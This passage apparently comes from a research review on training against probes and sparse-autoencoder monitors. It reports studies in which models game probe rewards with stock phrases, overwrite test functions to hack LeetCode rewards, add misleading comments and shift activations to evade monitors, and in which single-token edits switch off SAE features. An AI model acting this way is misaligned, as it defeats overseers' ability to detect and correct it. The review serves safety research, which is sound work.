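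*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* says that a developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one later, but warns that regularly refitting the probe during training could produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all. The fine-tuning results agree with the prediction about fixed probes. Refitting has not had the predicted effect so far in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where new linear probes still detected dishonesty almost perfectly after training with continual refitting.

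### The same probe as a selector and as a reward

The Stanford experiment, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), is a student project for a reinforcement-learning course and has not been peer reviewed. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, given 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, the model can answer 97 − 46 + 11. A short program can check any answer exactly, so the students always knew whether an answer with a high probe score was correct.

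They started with a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that solved 29% of the problems. Reinforcement learning with the program's verdict as the reward raised this to 55%. The students then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. On held-out problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98.

The probe worked well for selecting answers. The model made 16 attempts at each of 406 problems, and keeping the attempt with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. A model three times as large gained 8.6 points. The smaller model got 98% right when it answered only the half of the problems on which the probe was most confident.

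Yeung and Ramaswamy next made the probe's score the only reward and trained for 100 steps. In a run that began from the stronger model, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy in the training log fell 25 points, from 57% to 32%. Measured by the final evaluation instead, the loss was 31 points. A second run began from the weaker, fine-tuned model and ended with a similar score, and its accuracy on the final evaluation fell 22 points, from 29% to 7%.

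In the first run, accuracy fell mostly after step 40. Over the first 40 steps, the average score climbed to 0.69 and accuracy slipped only from 57% to 53%. By step 60, accuracy was below 39%. A developer who checked the model only in the early stages could have concluded that the reward was fairly harmless.

The students traced the failure to the style of the responses. They counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "step by step" and claims to have verified the answer. In the stronger model, responses with more of these phrases were more often correct, and the probe had apparently learned to rely on them. At first 15% of responses contained at least three kinds, but after the second run all of them did, and the phrases were by then almost unrelated to correctness. For the problem with 97, 11 and 46, that model announced a step-by-step analysis and answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which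 uses 97 twice and doesn't equal 62.

This also explains how the same probe could be good at selecting answers. Training made answers with three or more kinds of stock phrase the norm, but before training only about one in eight of the stronger model's wrong answers had that many, so there were rarely many misleading candidates among 16 ordinary attempts.

Selection can also fail if the score has little connection with success. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a test in which a robot-control model proposed several movements and the system chose among them using a score based on SAE features. The chosen movements scored much higher, but the robot completed one of four tasks, the same as when the system chose at random. Four tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate.

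Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less "gradient access" the model has to it. Gradient access can't explain why their result differs from Goodfire's, because both teams ran the probe on a separate copy of the model and used its score as a plain number, without differentiating through the probe.

They also report that the probe's direction gained influence over the model's answers. In the original model, pushing the activations along this direction affected accuracy about as much as pushing them in a random direction. After the first run, accuracy was eight points higher with a push along the probe's direction than with a random push at one strength, but five points lower at a higher strength. With 97 test cases, eight points is about eight answers, so this is weak evidence of a change.

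Two other designs avoided the collapse by keeping the program's verdict in the reward. In the first, the students multiplied the verdict by the probe's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. In the second, they used the probe to choose the four best of every eight attempts and trained the model only on those. Accuracy was 61.1% with the first design and 59.8% with the second, compared with 58.3% without the probe, but neither gain was statistically significant in the students' more cautious analysis. These designs offer little help where no exact check exists, which is where a developer would most want a probe reward.

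### Why did one model improve and the other get worse?

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation is secure.

| | Prasad and colleagues | Yeung and Ramaswamy |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Reward probe | Attention-based, reads the whole response | Linear, reads one token |
| Copy that the probe reads | Fixed throughout training | Reloaded each round from the latest model |
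| Other parts of the reward | Legibility, relevance, type of response | None |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Final check | Gemini with web search | Exact program |

The most important difference may be the examples used to fit the probes. Of the corrections Goodfire used to fit its correction probe, 73% failed to fix the error. Many of these were presumably fluent and specific, so the probe had to learn to distinguish true corrections from ones that only sound right. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not fit their probe on deliberately matched examples of methodical reasoning with correct and incorrect arithmetic. They suggest rewriting solutions in a neutral style before fitting a probe, but have not tested this.

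Ordinary accuracy figures wouldn't reveal such a weakness. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits reward probes to a small frozen model and finds that 100 training questions give nearly the same accuracy as 1,000 (F1 scores of 0.805 and 0.834). Both scores were measured on responses written before any model was trained to score well on the probe. The Countdown probe looked nearly perfect on the same kind of test.

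The type of probe could also matter. In early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), linear probes that read the last token or an average over all tokens were very sensitive to response length, and models easily evaded them as responses got longer. An attention-based probe was robust to length. But length alone can't explain the Countdown failure, because one run learned to write many answers in a row and the other to give a single answer early. Wehner and Fritz's averaged linear probes also remained accurate after DPO, where the training responses were fixed in advance.

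The Stanford copy was at most one round out of date, so drift in the model's activations could also have raised the scores. The change in style suggests that wording was a large part of the problem. Running the final responses through the original model would show how much of the increase came from wording alone.

Goodfire's extra checks would probably not have prevented the Countdown model's decline, because its wrong equations were legible and specific. A stronger KL penalty might have slowed the decline, as it did in some of Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector runs. But the two penalties are hard to compare, because Goodfire replaced its reference model partway through and trained for more steps, with far more responses per step.

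Gemma also had an easy honest way to earn reward, since it could retract a claim without knowing the right answer. The Countdown model had no such option, but it could have earned reward by solving more problems. Training the second run's starting model on the program's verdicts instead nearly doubled its accuracy, so the task was learnable and the probe's score caused the failure.

None of these experiments changed one of these features while holding the rest fixed. Countdown would suit such a test, because the program would immediately show any difference between the score and the truth. The students' runs with the probe as reward cost about $185 in total, so repeating them with a permanently frozen copy or an attention-based probe would be cheap.

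## Do probe penalties stop reward hacking or teach models to hide it?

In the Countdown experiment, the probe's score replaced an exact check as the reward. A more common problem is a useful reward with a loophole. A developer could use a probe to penalize responses that exploit it. Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda tested this on programming problems. A probe penalty eliminated the hacking in their preliminary results from December 2025, but in their much larger study of November 2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, most runs with a probe penalty still ended in hacking.

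### A loophole in the tests

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming website LeetCode. A response earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and 3 more if it passes every test. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution, but not that the model can replace this function by defining its own with the same name. The model can therefore write tests that any answer passes.

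A response counts as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones. Before training, hacks and attempted hacks made up 0.09% of responses. In the December experiments, the model discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, it hacked in 79% of evaluation cases, and in another 14% it replaced the tests but also solved the problem. The evaluation used different names for the test function, so the model had learned more than a single function name.

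### Penalizing and screening

Training can use a monitor in two ways. A penalty subtracts points from the reward of every response the monitor flags. In most of these experiments, the penalty is 3 points, the same number a response earns for passing the tests. Screening leaves flagged responses out of the update, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages them.

Suppose the model writes one correct solution, two honest failures and one hack, and the monitor flags only the hack. The advantages before rescaling are as follows.

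| Response | No monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| Each honest failure | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Hack | +1.5 | −0.75 | none |

The penalty makes the hack less likely, while screening only stops training from reinforcing it. This difference matters even with a perfect monitor. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to screen out every hack, four of ten runs still learned to hack. Training still reinforced correct solutions that also replaced the tests, so replacing tests became more common.

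Screening is also risky with an inaccurate monitor. In one December run, screening removed more than half of the responses, and the few undetected hacks then had a large influence on each update. But screening damaged the model's programming ability less than penalties did. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems.

### Did the probe beat a more accurate monitor?

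The December experiments compared three kinds of imperfect monitor: a linear probe, a language model acting as a judge, and a simulated monitor that used the true labels but flipped some of them at random. Each condition had three runs. When the probe was used as a penalty, no run learned to hack, although the probe classified only 80% of responses correctly during training. With the simulated monitor at 90% accuracy, one run learned to hack, which brought the average hacking rate to 15%. The researchers suggested that the probe might detect precursors of hacking in the activations.

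However, the two accuracy figures aren't comparable. The runs with the probe penalty produced at most three hacks each, out of about 51,000 responses, so the probe's 80% accuracy is almost entirely the share of honest responses it correctly passed. It is very little evidence of how many hacks the probe would catch. The simulated monitor, by design, missed 10% of hacks. The one failed run is also weak evidence. If the two monitors were equally good and one of the six runs failed, that run would be equally likely to have used either monitor.

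The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training, but it flagged most hacks. Using it as a penalty gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening learned to hack.

A minority of runs showed signs of evasion. In runs that learned to hack despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, the responses grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. In another, the model added more comments to its hacks, and some of them misdescribed the code. The researchers treated these observations as preliminary because they came from so few runs.

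### Ten runs instead of three

The November study used ten runs per condition, trained for twice as many steps and changed the monitors. Its main probe was trained on general examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, with no examples of the programming hack. The main judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model from the same family as the one being trained. In most runs, the model still learned to hack when either monitor was used as a penalty. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as the probe and the judge at preventing hacking and preserving performance.

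This reverses the December ranking, but the probes were very different. The December probe was trained on responses from models that had already discovered this kind of hack. When Wong and colleagues fitted a probe on such responses in the larger study, it again suppressed hacking. That specific hack may have been much easier to detect than deception in general.

The monitors' error rates explain part of the result. The researchers calculate that, if honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, a hack earns an average of 0.8 points against the 90% monitor and an honest attempt earns about 1.25. The same calculation can be done for the other monitors, using the error rates the researchers measured before training.

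| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Other responses flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Deception probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 4% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

The deception probe missed so many hacks that hacking would have been worthwhile even if the model did nothing to evade it. The 70% monitor deterred hacking at least as well as the judge, even though it makes a hack worth twice as much as an honest attempt. By these averages the judge should have done better, so its errors must have been more damaging than one would expect from their number.

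### Errors that training can exploit

The simulated monitor errs at random, so the 90% monitor catches nine out of ten hacks of any kind. A real monitor's errors follow patterns, and the model can learn to write responses that trigger them. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks at the start of training and misses only those that come with a long explanation. A model that learns to add a long explanation to every hack earns the full 3.5 points for each one. A monitor that misses half of all hacks at random would still cut the average reward per hack to 2 points.

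A developer can also make up for random errors with a larger penalty. Let a be the monitor's accuracy on every kind of response, p the success rate of honest attempts and P the penalty. A hack earns 3.5 − aP on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − (1 − a)P. Hacking therefore pays better only if

3(1 − p) > (2a − 1)P.

If the monitor is 70% accurate and honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, a penalty above about 4.9 points would make honest attempts a better choice than hacking. It would also punish many honest responses, which can slow learning. But no penalty is large enough to deter hacking if the model can reliably write hacks that the monitor misses, because those hacks are never penalized.

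You can't tell from a monitor's average accuracy whether its errors are exploitable. On held-out responses, the Qwen3 judge and another judge, GLM 5.1, each classified about 85% correctly and caught 67% of hacks. But models trained with the Qwen3 judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, while those trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%. Wong and colleagues found that stronger judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though they tested only four judges.

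No single feature of the hacks fully explains how they evaded the Qwen3 judge. For example, an explanation followed the code in 29% of hacks under the judge's penalty, compared with 5% when there was no monitor, but this and the other features found were each only weakly correlated with the judge's errors. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs examined, and the accuracy of three judges not used in those runs fell by 30% to 34%. A second judge may therefore add little protection if it has similar weaknesses.

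### Evasion through outputs came first

The deception probe ran on the activations of the model being trained, so a model could evade it by changing either its text or its activations. To tell these apart, the researchers also ran the probe on the original model. The trained models first learned to write hacks that the probe missed even on the original model. Once hacking had become common, their activations shifted too. By the end of training, the probe's score for the same text was on average 0.24 lower on the trained models than on the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

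Training never backpropagated through the probe, so ordinary policy-gradient updates were enough to change the model's activations in ways that evaded it. The change was mostly around the layer that the probe read. Similar probes at much earlier and later layers showed no comparable drop.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers also used a probe's score to discourage reward hacking, and the model hacked less while still doing well on the task. When they let gradients pass through the score, the original probe became much less accurate even though the hacking had stopped, but a newly fitted linear probe could still detect hacking. Across the experiments, the original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. An ordinary reward penalty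 therefore does not always teach a model to evade the probe by changing its activations, although the LeetCode experiments show that it can.

A probe can get worse at detecting hacks even if the model never hacks. In one of the LeetCode runs, Wong and colleagues set a low threshold for the deception probe. It initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them false alarms, because no hacking occurred. Over 400 steps, the activations shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. This made the probe more accurate on that run's honest responses, but it caught only 48% of a saved set of hacks, down from 89% before training. The run looked like a complete success from the model's behaviour, even though the probe had become much less able to detect a hack that might appear later.

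The probe fitted on examples of the hack from three earlier training runs had a similar problem. When the researchers repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, its scores did not drift. In seven runs that used the training problems in a different order, hacking stayed suppressed but the scores fell by an average of 0.32. Developers can rarely afford to do a large training run twice, first to collect examples and then to train with the probe.

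### How strong should the penalty be?

A weak penalty can leave even a detected hack with a higher reward than an honest attempt, as in the earlier example with four programs. With the penalty at half its usual strength, a detected hack still earns 2 points, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success averages 1.55. In these experiments, models given weak or infrequent penalties learned to hack without first learning to evade the monitor.

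Stronger and more frequent penalties reduced hacking, but they were also weakly correlated with more drift in the probe's scores. The harshest penalty subtracted up to 6 points in proportion to the probe's score. In 40% of runs with this penalty, the model stopped trying to solve problems and wrote useless code, such as a program that prints "Hello, world!". These responses earned little reward but avoided most of the penalty. The researchers count this as evasion.

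Screening with a probe completely prevented evasion through activations, although models still learned to write hacks that the probe missed. A likely reason is that screening does not reward a low score in itself. Under the usual penalty, a failed solution earns 3 points more if it passes the monitor than if it is flagged, so training favours whatever lowered the score. Screening instead removes the flagged solution from the comparison. Screening had no such advantage with the judges.

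Training on easier problems also reduced hacking. By the inequality above, with the 90% monitor and the usual penalty, hacking earns more reward on average than honest attempts only if honest attempts succeed less than 20% of the time. The standard training problems were right at this limit, with a starting success rate of 20%. On an easier set with a starting rate of 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems barely changed the results.

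Another option, inoculation prompting, does not optimize against a monitor. During training, developers tell the model that it may use the loophole, and they remove the instruction afterwards. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models hacked almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. Results were less consistent in the December LeetCode experiments, where some inoculated models rarely hacked afterwards and others still hacked most of the time.

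### Sycophancy and invented facts

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper for ICLR 2026, added a medical environment to the LeetCode one. In it, models trained with the best interventions performed as well as models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The later study added a third environment, writing biographies. According to its ICML 2026 abstract, better-designed monitors cut hacking in the two new environments from 70–100% to zero. The November version contains only the more cautious claim that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, and its detailed results support that wording.

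In the medical environment, the model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. A penalty from a sycophancy probe had no effect. Wong and colleagues then lowered the probe's threshold, used easier questions and replaced the penalty with screening. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and medical performance fell by 1.2 points.

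The probe was still poor, with an AUROC of 0.65. At the original threshold, it caught 18% of sycophantic answers and classified 62% of all answers correctly. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% of sycophantic answers but also flagged 48% of non-sycophantic answers, and it classified 61% of all answers correctly. Lowering the threshold was one of the changes that made the intervention work, although it didn't improve the probe's overall accuracy.

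The biography environment rewards a model for the number of facts it includes, their accuracy and the quality of its writing, with double weight on the number of facts. Models learned to invent facts. With a stronger judge and a lower threshold, the improved penalty reduced this behaviour by 86.2 points, while the improved probe intervention reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hallucinations in its original examples, but only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training.

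### Penalizing a "shortcut" direction

A monitor may not need examples of the hack. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a direction in activation space that represents taking shortcuts in general. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. One pair contrasts closing support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, with fixing the underlying problem. They computed the direction by averaging the difference in activations between the two sentences across 60 pairs, and it classified the other 20 pairs correctly.

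Wu and Tang then trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, in a LeetCode environment with a similar loophole and the same rewards. The models tried to replace the tests almost immediately, but usually failed because their solutions did not pass the new tests either. They went back to honest attempts for a while, then learned to write tests that check nothing. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the models returned to hacking sooner. Projecting a response's activations onto the shortcut direction separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97.

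Their method, Advantage Modification, uses this projection to reduce rewards before training calculates the advantages. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a response's shortcut score exceeds the average for its group. In the more successful version, a response with a positive z receives

r′ = r · (1 − α · sigmoid(z)),

where r is its original reward and α sets the strength of the penalty. Other responses keep their full reward.

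| Model | Hacking, no intervention | Hacking, language-model judge | Hacking, Advantage Modification | Problems solved, no intervention | Problems solved, Advantage Modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |

The method reduced hacking to 18.1% on Qwen3-4B and 16.0% on Qwen3-8B. It also recovered much of the lost performance, since models trained normally without the loophole solved 15.2% and 6.8% of the problems.

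The results depend heavily on α. At α = 2, the setting in the table, any response with an above-average shortcut score loses its entire reward or ends up below zero, so the method works more like a threshold at the group's average than a gradual discount. A successful hack with z = 1 falls from 3.5 points to −1.6. At α = 1, the same hack keeps 0.94 points, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, and Phi-4-mini hacked 84% of the time. Even if every response in a group is a hack, those with average or lower scores keep their full reward.

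Wu and Tang write that they take the score from the last token of the prompt, but all responses in a group share the same prompt, so their scores would be identical and the penalty would never apply. The reported effect must come from scores that differ between responses, presumably because the activations include the response.

Wu and Tang did not test whether the penalized models had learned to evade the score. They re-extracted the shortcut direction from models that had learned to hack without a penalty, and it was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, but those models' training did not reward changing it. Under Advantage Modification, a hack with a below-average shortcut score receives the full 3.5 points, so training favours such hacks. Phi-4-mini still hacked about a quarter of the time after this training, and Wu and Tang do not report whether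 those hacks had low shortcut scores.

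## Are sparse-autoencoder features reliable enough for monitoring?

In the reward-hacking experiments, each monitor was built to detect something its developers had chosen in advance, such as deception or taking shortcuts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labelled examples, and developers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. An operator could watch a feature labelled "deceiving the user" without first collecting examples of deception, or scan all the active features for anything unexpected. Both uses require a feature to be active whenever the text has the meaning its label describes.

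### How an SAE chooses its active features

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activations h by a matrix W_enc and adds an offset, giving each feature in the dictionary a raw score. The sparsity rule φ then sets most of these scores to zero. Features with a positive value in z are active. The decoder multiplies each active feature's fixed vector by the feature's value and adds the results to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

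In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of this kind on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The activations contain 768 numbers, and the largest SAE has 12,288 features, of which at most 128 can be active at once. It uses the top-k rule, which keeps the k highest raw scores and sets all other scores and any negative ones to zero. Another common rule, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold.

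A small change in the activations can change which features are active. Suppose the activations h are two numbers, the dictionary has four features, k is 2 and the offsets are zero. The activations shift from (2, 1) to (2.02, 0.98), a change of just over 1% of their length.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Score before | Value in z before | Score after | Value in z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
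| A | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 |
| C | (0.7, −0.42) | 0.98 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.50 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 |

Feature B's raw score falls by only 0.02, but C overtakes it, so B's value in z falls from 1.00 to zero. The score of a linear probe with the same weights as B would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.98. JumpReLU can have the same effect without competition between features. If B's threshold were 0.99, B would become inactive here too.

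### Do features survive a paraphrase?

Huang and colleagues found that rewording a sentence can deactivate a feature. In one case, a feature ranked 128th, the last active place, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. Across all active features, those closest to the cutoff dropped out after 94.1% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it after 0.6%.

Rarely active features were the most likely to turn off when a text was paraphrased. In the largest SAE, features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs remained active after 58.5% of paraphrases, compared with 95.6% for features active on at least half of inputs. On a larger set of texts not used to design the study, the figure for rare features was 46.7%. This is a problem for monitoring, because a feature for serious misconduct would presumably be rare in ordinary text. However, some rare features may represent particular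 words or punctuation, and those should change when the wording does.

Allowing more features to be active at once made the rare ones less reliable. When Huang and colleagues raised this limit, k, from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that stayed active when the text was paraphrased fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though the SAE reconstructed the activations more accurately. Dictionary size made little difference in their tests, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found that features became less reliable on average as dictionaries grew, in seven kinds of SAE. That study tested features on new texts with the same meaning as the texts that normally activate them, and many features with a clear interpretation often failed to activate. Human reviewers confirmed that the new texts were similar.

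### What one changed token can do

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested changes chosen to disrupt the features. They call an SAE robust if a small edit to a text changes its features only slightly and if unrelated texts have different features. They measure the size of an edit by the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. To compare the features of two texts, they use the concept overlap,

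overlap = |I(z) ∩ I(z′)| / k,

where I(z) is the set of the k most active features for one text and I(z′) is the same set for the other. They set k to the number of features active on a reference text. If k is 100 and the two sets share 25 features, the overlap is 25%.

Li and colleagues used published JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B and a published top-k SAE for Llama3-8B. The texts were mostly between 5 and 30 tokens long and included harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and sentences about art. For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, they selected 200 pairs of unrelated texts. They changed or added a single token in one text of each pair, repeated this for every position, and averaged the results.

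Changing one token typically reduced the overlap with the original text's features to between 20% and 30%. The researchers had selected pairs of unrelated texts whose features overlapped by less than 30%, or 35% for Gemma2-2B, so the edited text often shared about as few features with its original as a text on another subject would. When they chose the token to make the features resemble those of the unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled.

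They then tried to switch individual features on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of the selected features, and with about 90% when switching an active feature off. They consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activation, probably because many of these are "dead" features that no input activates. In a separate case study, they took features with clear, consistent labels in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and switched them off on the sentences that activate them most strongly.

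These results rest on the assumption that a small edit changes a text's meaning only slightly. But replacing "rise" with "fall" in a five-word headline reverses its meaning, so the features should change. Li and colleagues ran two further tests that help separate such cases from failures of the SAE.

The researchers fitted a linear probe for each dataset, using the same activations as the SAE, to detect a general property such as whether a request is harmful or a film review is positive. The probes classified at least 90% of the original texts correctly. On the edited texts, their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and it did not rise at all in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. A probe could therefore still detect the general property in the language model's activations, so much of the fragility comes from how the SAE encodes them.

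The activations may still have changed considerably in directions that the probes don't measure. The comparison also favours the probes, because Li and colleagues chose each token to disrupt the SAE features, never to change a probe's output. They also compared a probe for one general property with the whole set of SAE features, which also represent specific details. A harmfulness classifier fitted on the SAE features might have remained stable under the same edits, but they did not test one.

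**Ordinary synonyms.** Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym.

| Change to the text | Overlap with the original's features | Selected features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Token chosen to disrupt the features | about 20–30% | about 90% |
| Ordinary synonym | 66–73% | 0% |

Swapping a word for a harmless synonym replaced roughly a third of the most active features. An operator who flags unusual combinations of features would have to tolerate changes of this size, and so could miss a dangerous change just as large. A monitor that tracks one strongly active feature would not have this problem, because no synonym switched off any of the selected features.

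However, the 0% applies only to the kind of features that Li and colleagues used to test switching off, which were those most active on the original text. Such features are usually far above the cutoff, and they also rarely dropped out after a paraphrase in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A feature that is only weakly active when a model misbehaves would be much less reliable.

### Do SAE-based detectors beat plain probes?

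A developer who has labelled examples can fit a classifier on SAE features instead of on the raw activations. Researchers had reason to expect this to work better, because if each feature represents one concept, a classifier that uses only a few should be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* tried SAE features for this reason.

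Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE-based classifiers on 113 classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. They fitted a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes, and compared it with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods. They also tested small training sets, unbalanced classes and incorrect labels, where they expected SAEs to help most. SAE features brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

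When SAE-based classifiers and plain probes both used only the last token, the SAE-based classifiers did better on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE-based classifiers could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also use the whole text, through an attention probe, so much of the SAE-based classifiers' apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

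Kantamneni and colleagues also found that classifiers did better with SAEs that allow more active features. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that, with the top-k rule, allowing more active features makes individual rare features less reliable. The SAE that works best for a fitted classifier may therefore work poorly for an operator who wants to watch individual features.

SAE-based classifiers often did worse than plain probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because the French phrase did not activate it at all. The label did not show that the feature works mainly in English. Labels can also be wrong. A feature labelled as names of researchers and scientific authors detected references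 to Italy with an AUROC of 0.989.

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar weakness on a task closer to real monitoring, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Their test set included harmful requests disguised in ways absent from the training data, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful. A linear probe reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on this set. Single SAE features could not fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

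This is partly because ĥ only approximates h. When Smith and colleagues fitted a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed to generalize. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which plain probes detected deception better than SAE-based ones. Cundy and Gleave also tried an SAE-based lie detector but used a plain probe in their main experiments.

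Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such comparisons do not test how well an SAE breaks down activations into concepts. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a classifier limited to a few features might not generalize better than a plain probe. A co-author of the post replied that if SAEs are justified by their practical use, they should help with tasks like detecting harmful intent, so failing where a simple probe succeeds still counts against them. The reply is more relevant to a developer choosing a monitor for a known property, who needs accurate detection whatever the reason for the SAE's failure.

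Marks suggested a fairer test, in which people use the labels to decide which features a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar test, in which OpenAI's o1 model ranked eight features by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. These gains were much smaller than the drop in the classifiers' AUROC when the text changed.

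SAE features were more useful for finding mistakes in the training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful and harmless examples well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this imbalance before fitting their detectors, which probably helped the plain probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that often didn't match the labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the labels were wrong, and on those sentences the feature was more accurate than a probe fitted to the faulty labels. They also found the labelling errors with a plain probe, so an SAE wasn't essential.

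### Can better training make features more reliable?

Li and colleagues do not reject SAEs because of these results. They propose that future methods could remove noise from the features and isolate the reliable signals, and that their own tests could identify features to exclude. The simplest filter would ignore features close to the cutoff. This should help with ordinary rewording but would protect less against deliberately chosen edits, which also switched off most of the strongly active features.

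Huang and colleagues tried to train an SAE with more stable features. They used pairs of texts with the same meaning. If a feature was active on the first text, they added a penalty unless, on the second text, it scored far enough above the features just below the cutoff. On new texts, this raised the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase from 46.7% to 55.5%, and the reconstruction error hardly changed. The method gained 1.7 percentage points on a small Qwen model. On Gemma-2-9B the change was −0.8 points, which is within the noise.

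Huang and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, training the SAE to leave a wide gap between the last active feature and the next one. This reduced survival among rare features from 58.5% to 42.8% on their original set of texts and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli et al., 2026) addresses a related problem called feature absorption. When two concepts often occur together, an SAE can represent both with the feature for the more specific concept, so that fewer features are active. For example, a general deception feature might stay inactive on financial fraud because another feature already covers fraud. To break up these co-occurrences, the researchers replaced 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training texts with an ellipsis. Classifiers fitted on the resulting features improved on unfamiliar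 data by 1.48% for a small Pythia model and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on the raw activations still performed better.

Neither study tested edits chosen to disrupt the features, so neither shows that its method would withstand Li and colleagues' test. Other work addresses a different instability, in which two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points learn different features. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a method that makes features much more consistent between such runs. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that vary tend to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments, while the consistent ones more often represent broader concepts. A consistent feature would let a developer replace an SAE without finding and labeling the feature again, but it could still stop activating when someone rewords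 a sentence.

### From changed inputs to training

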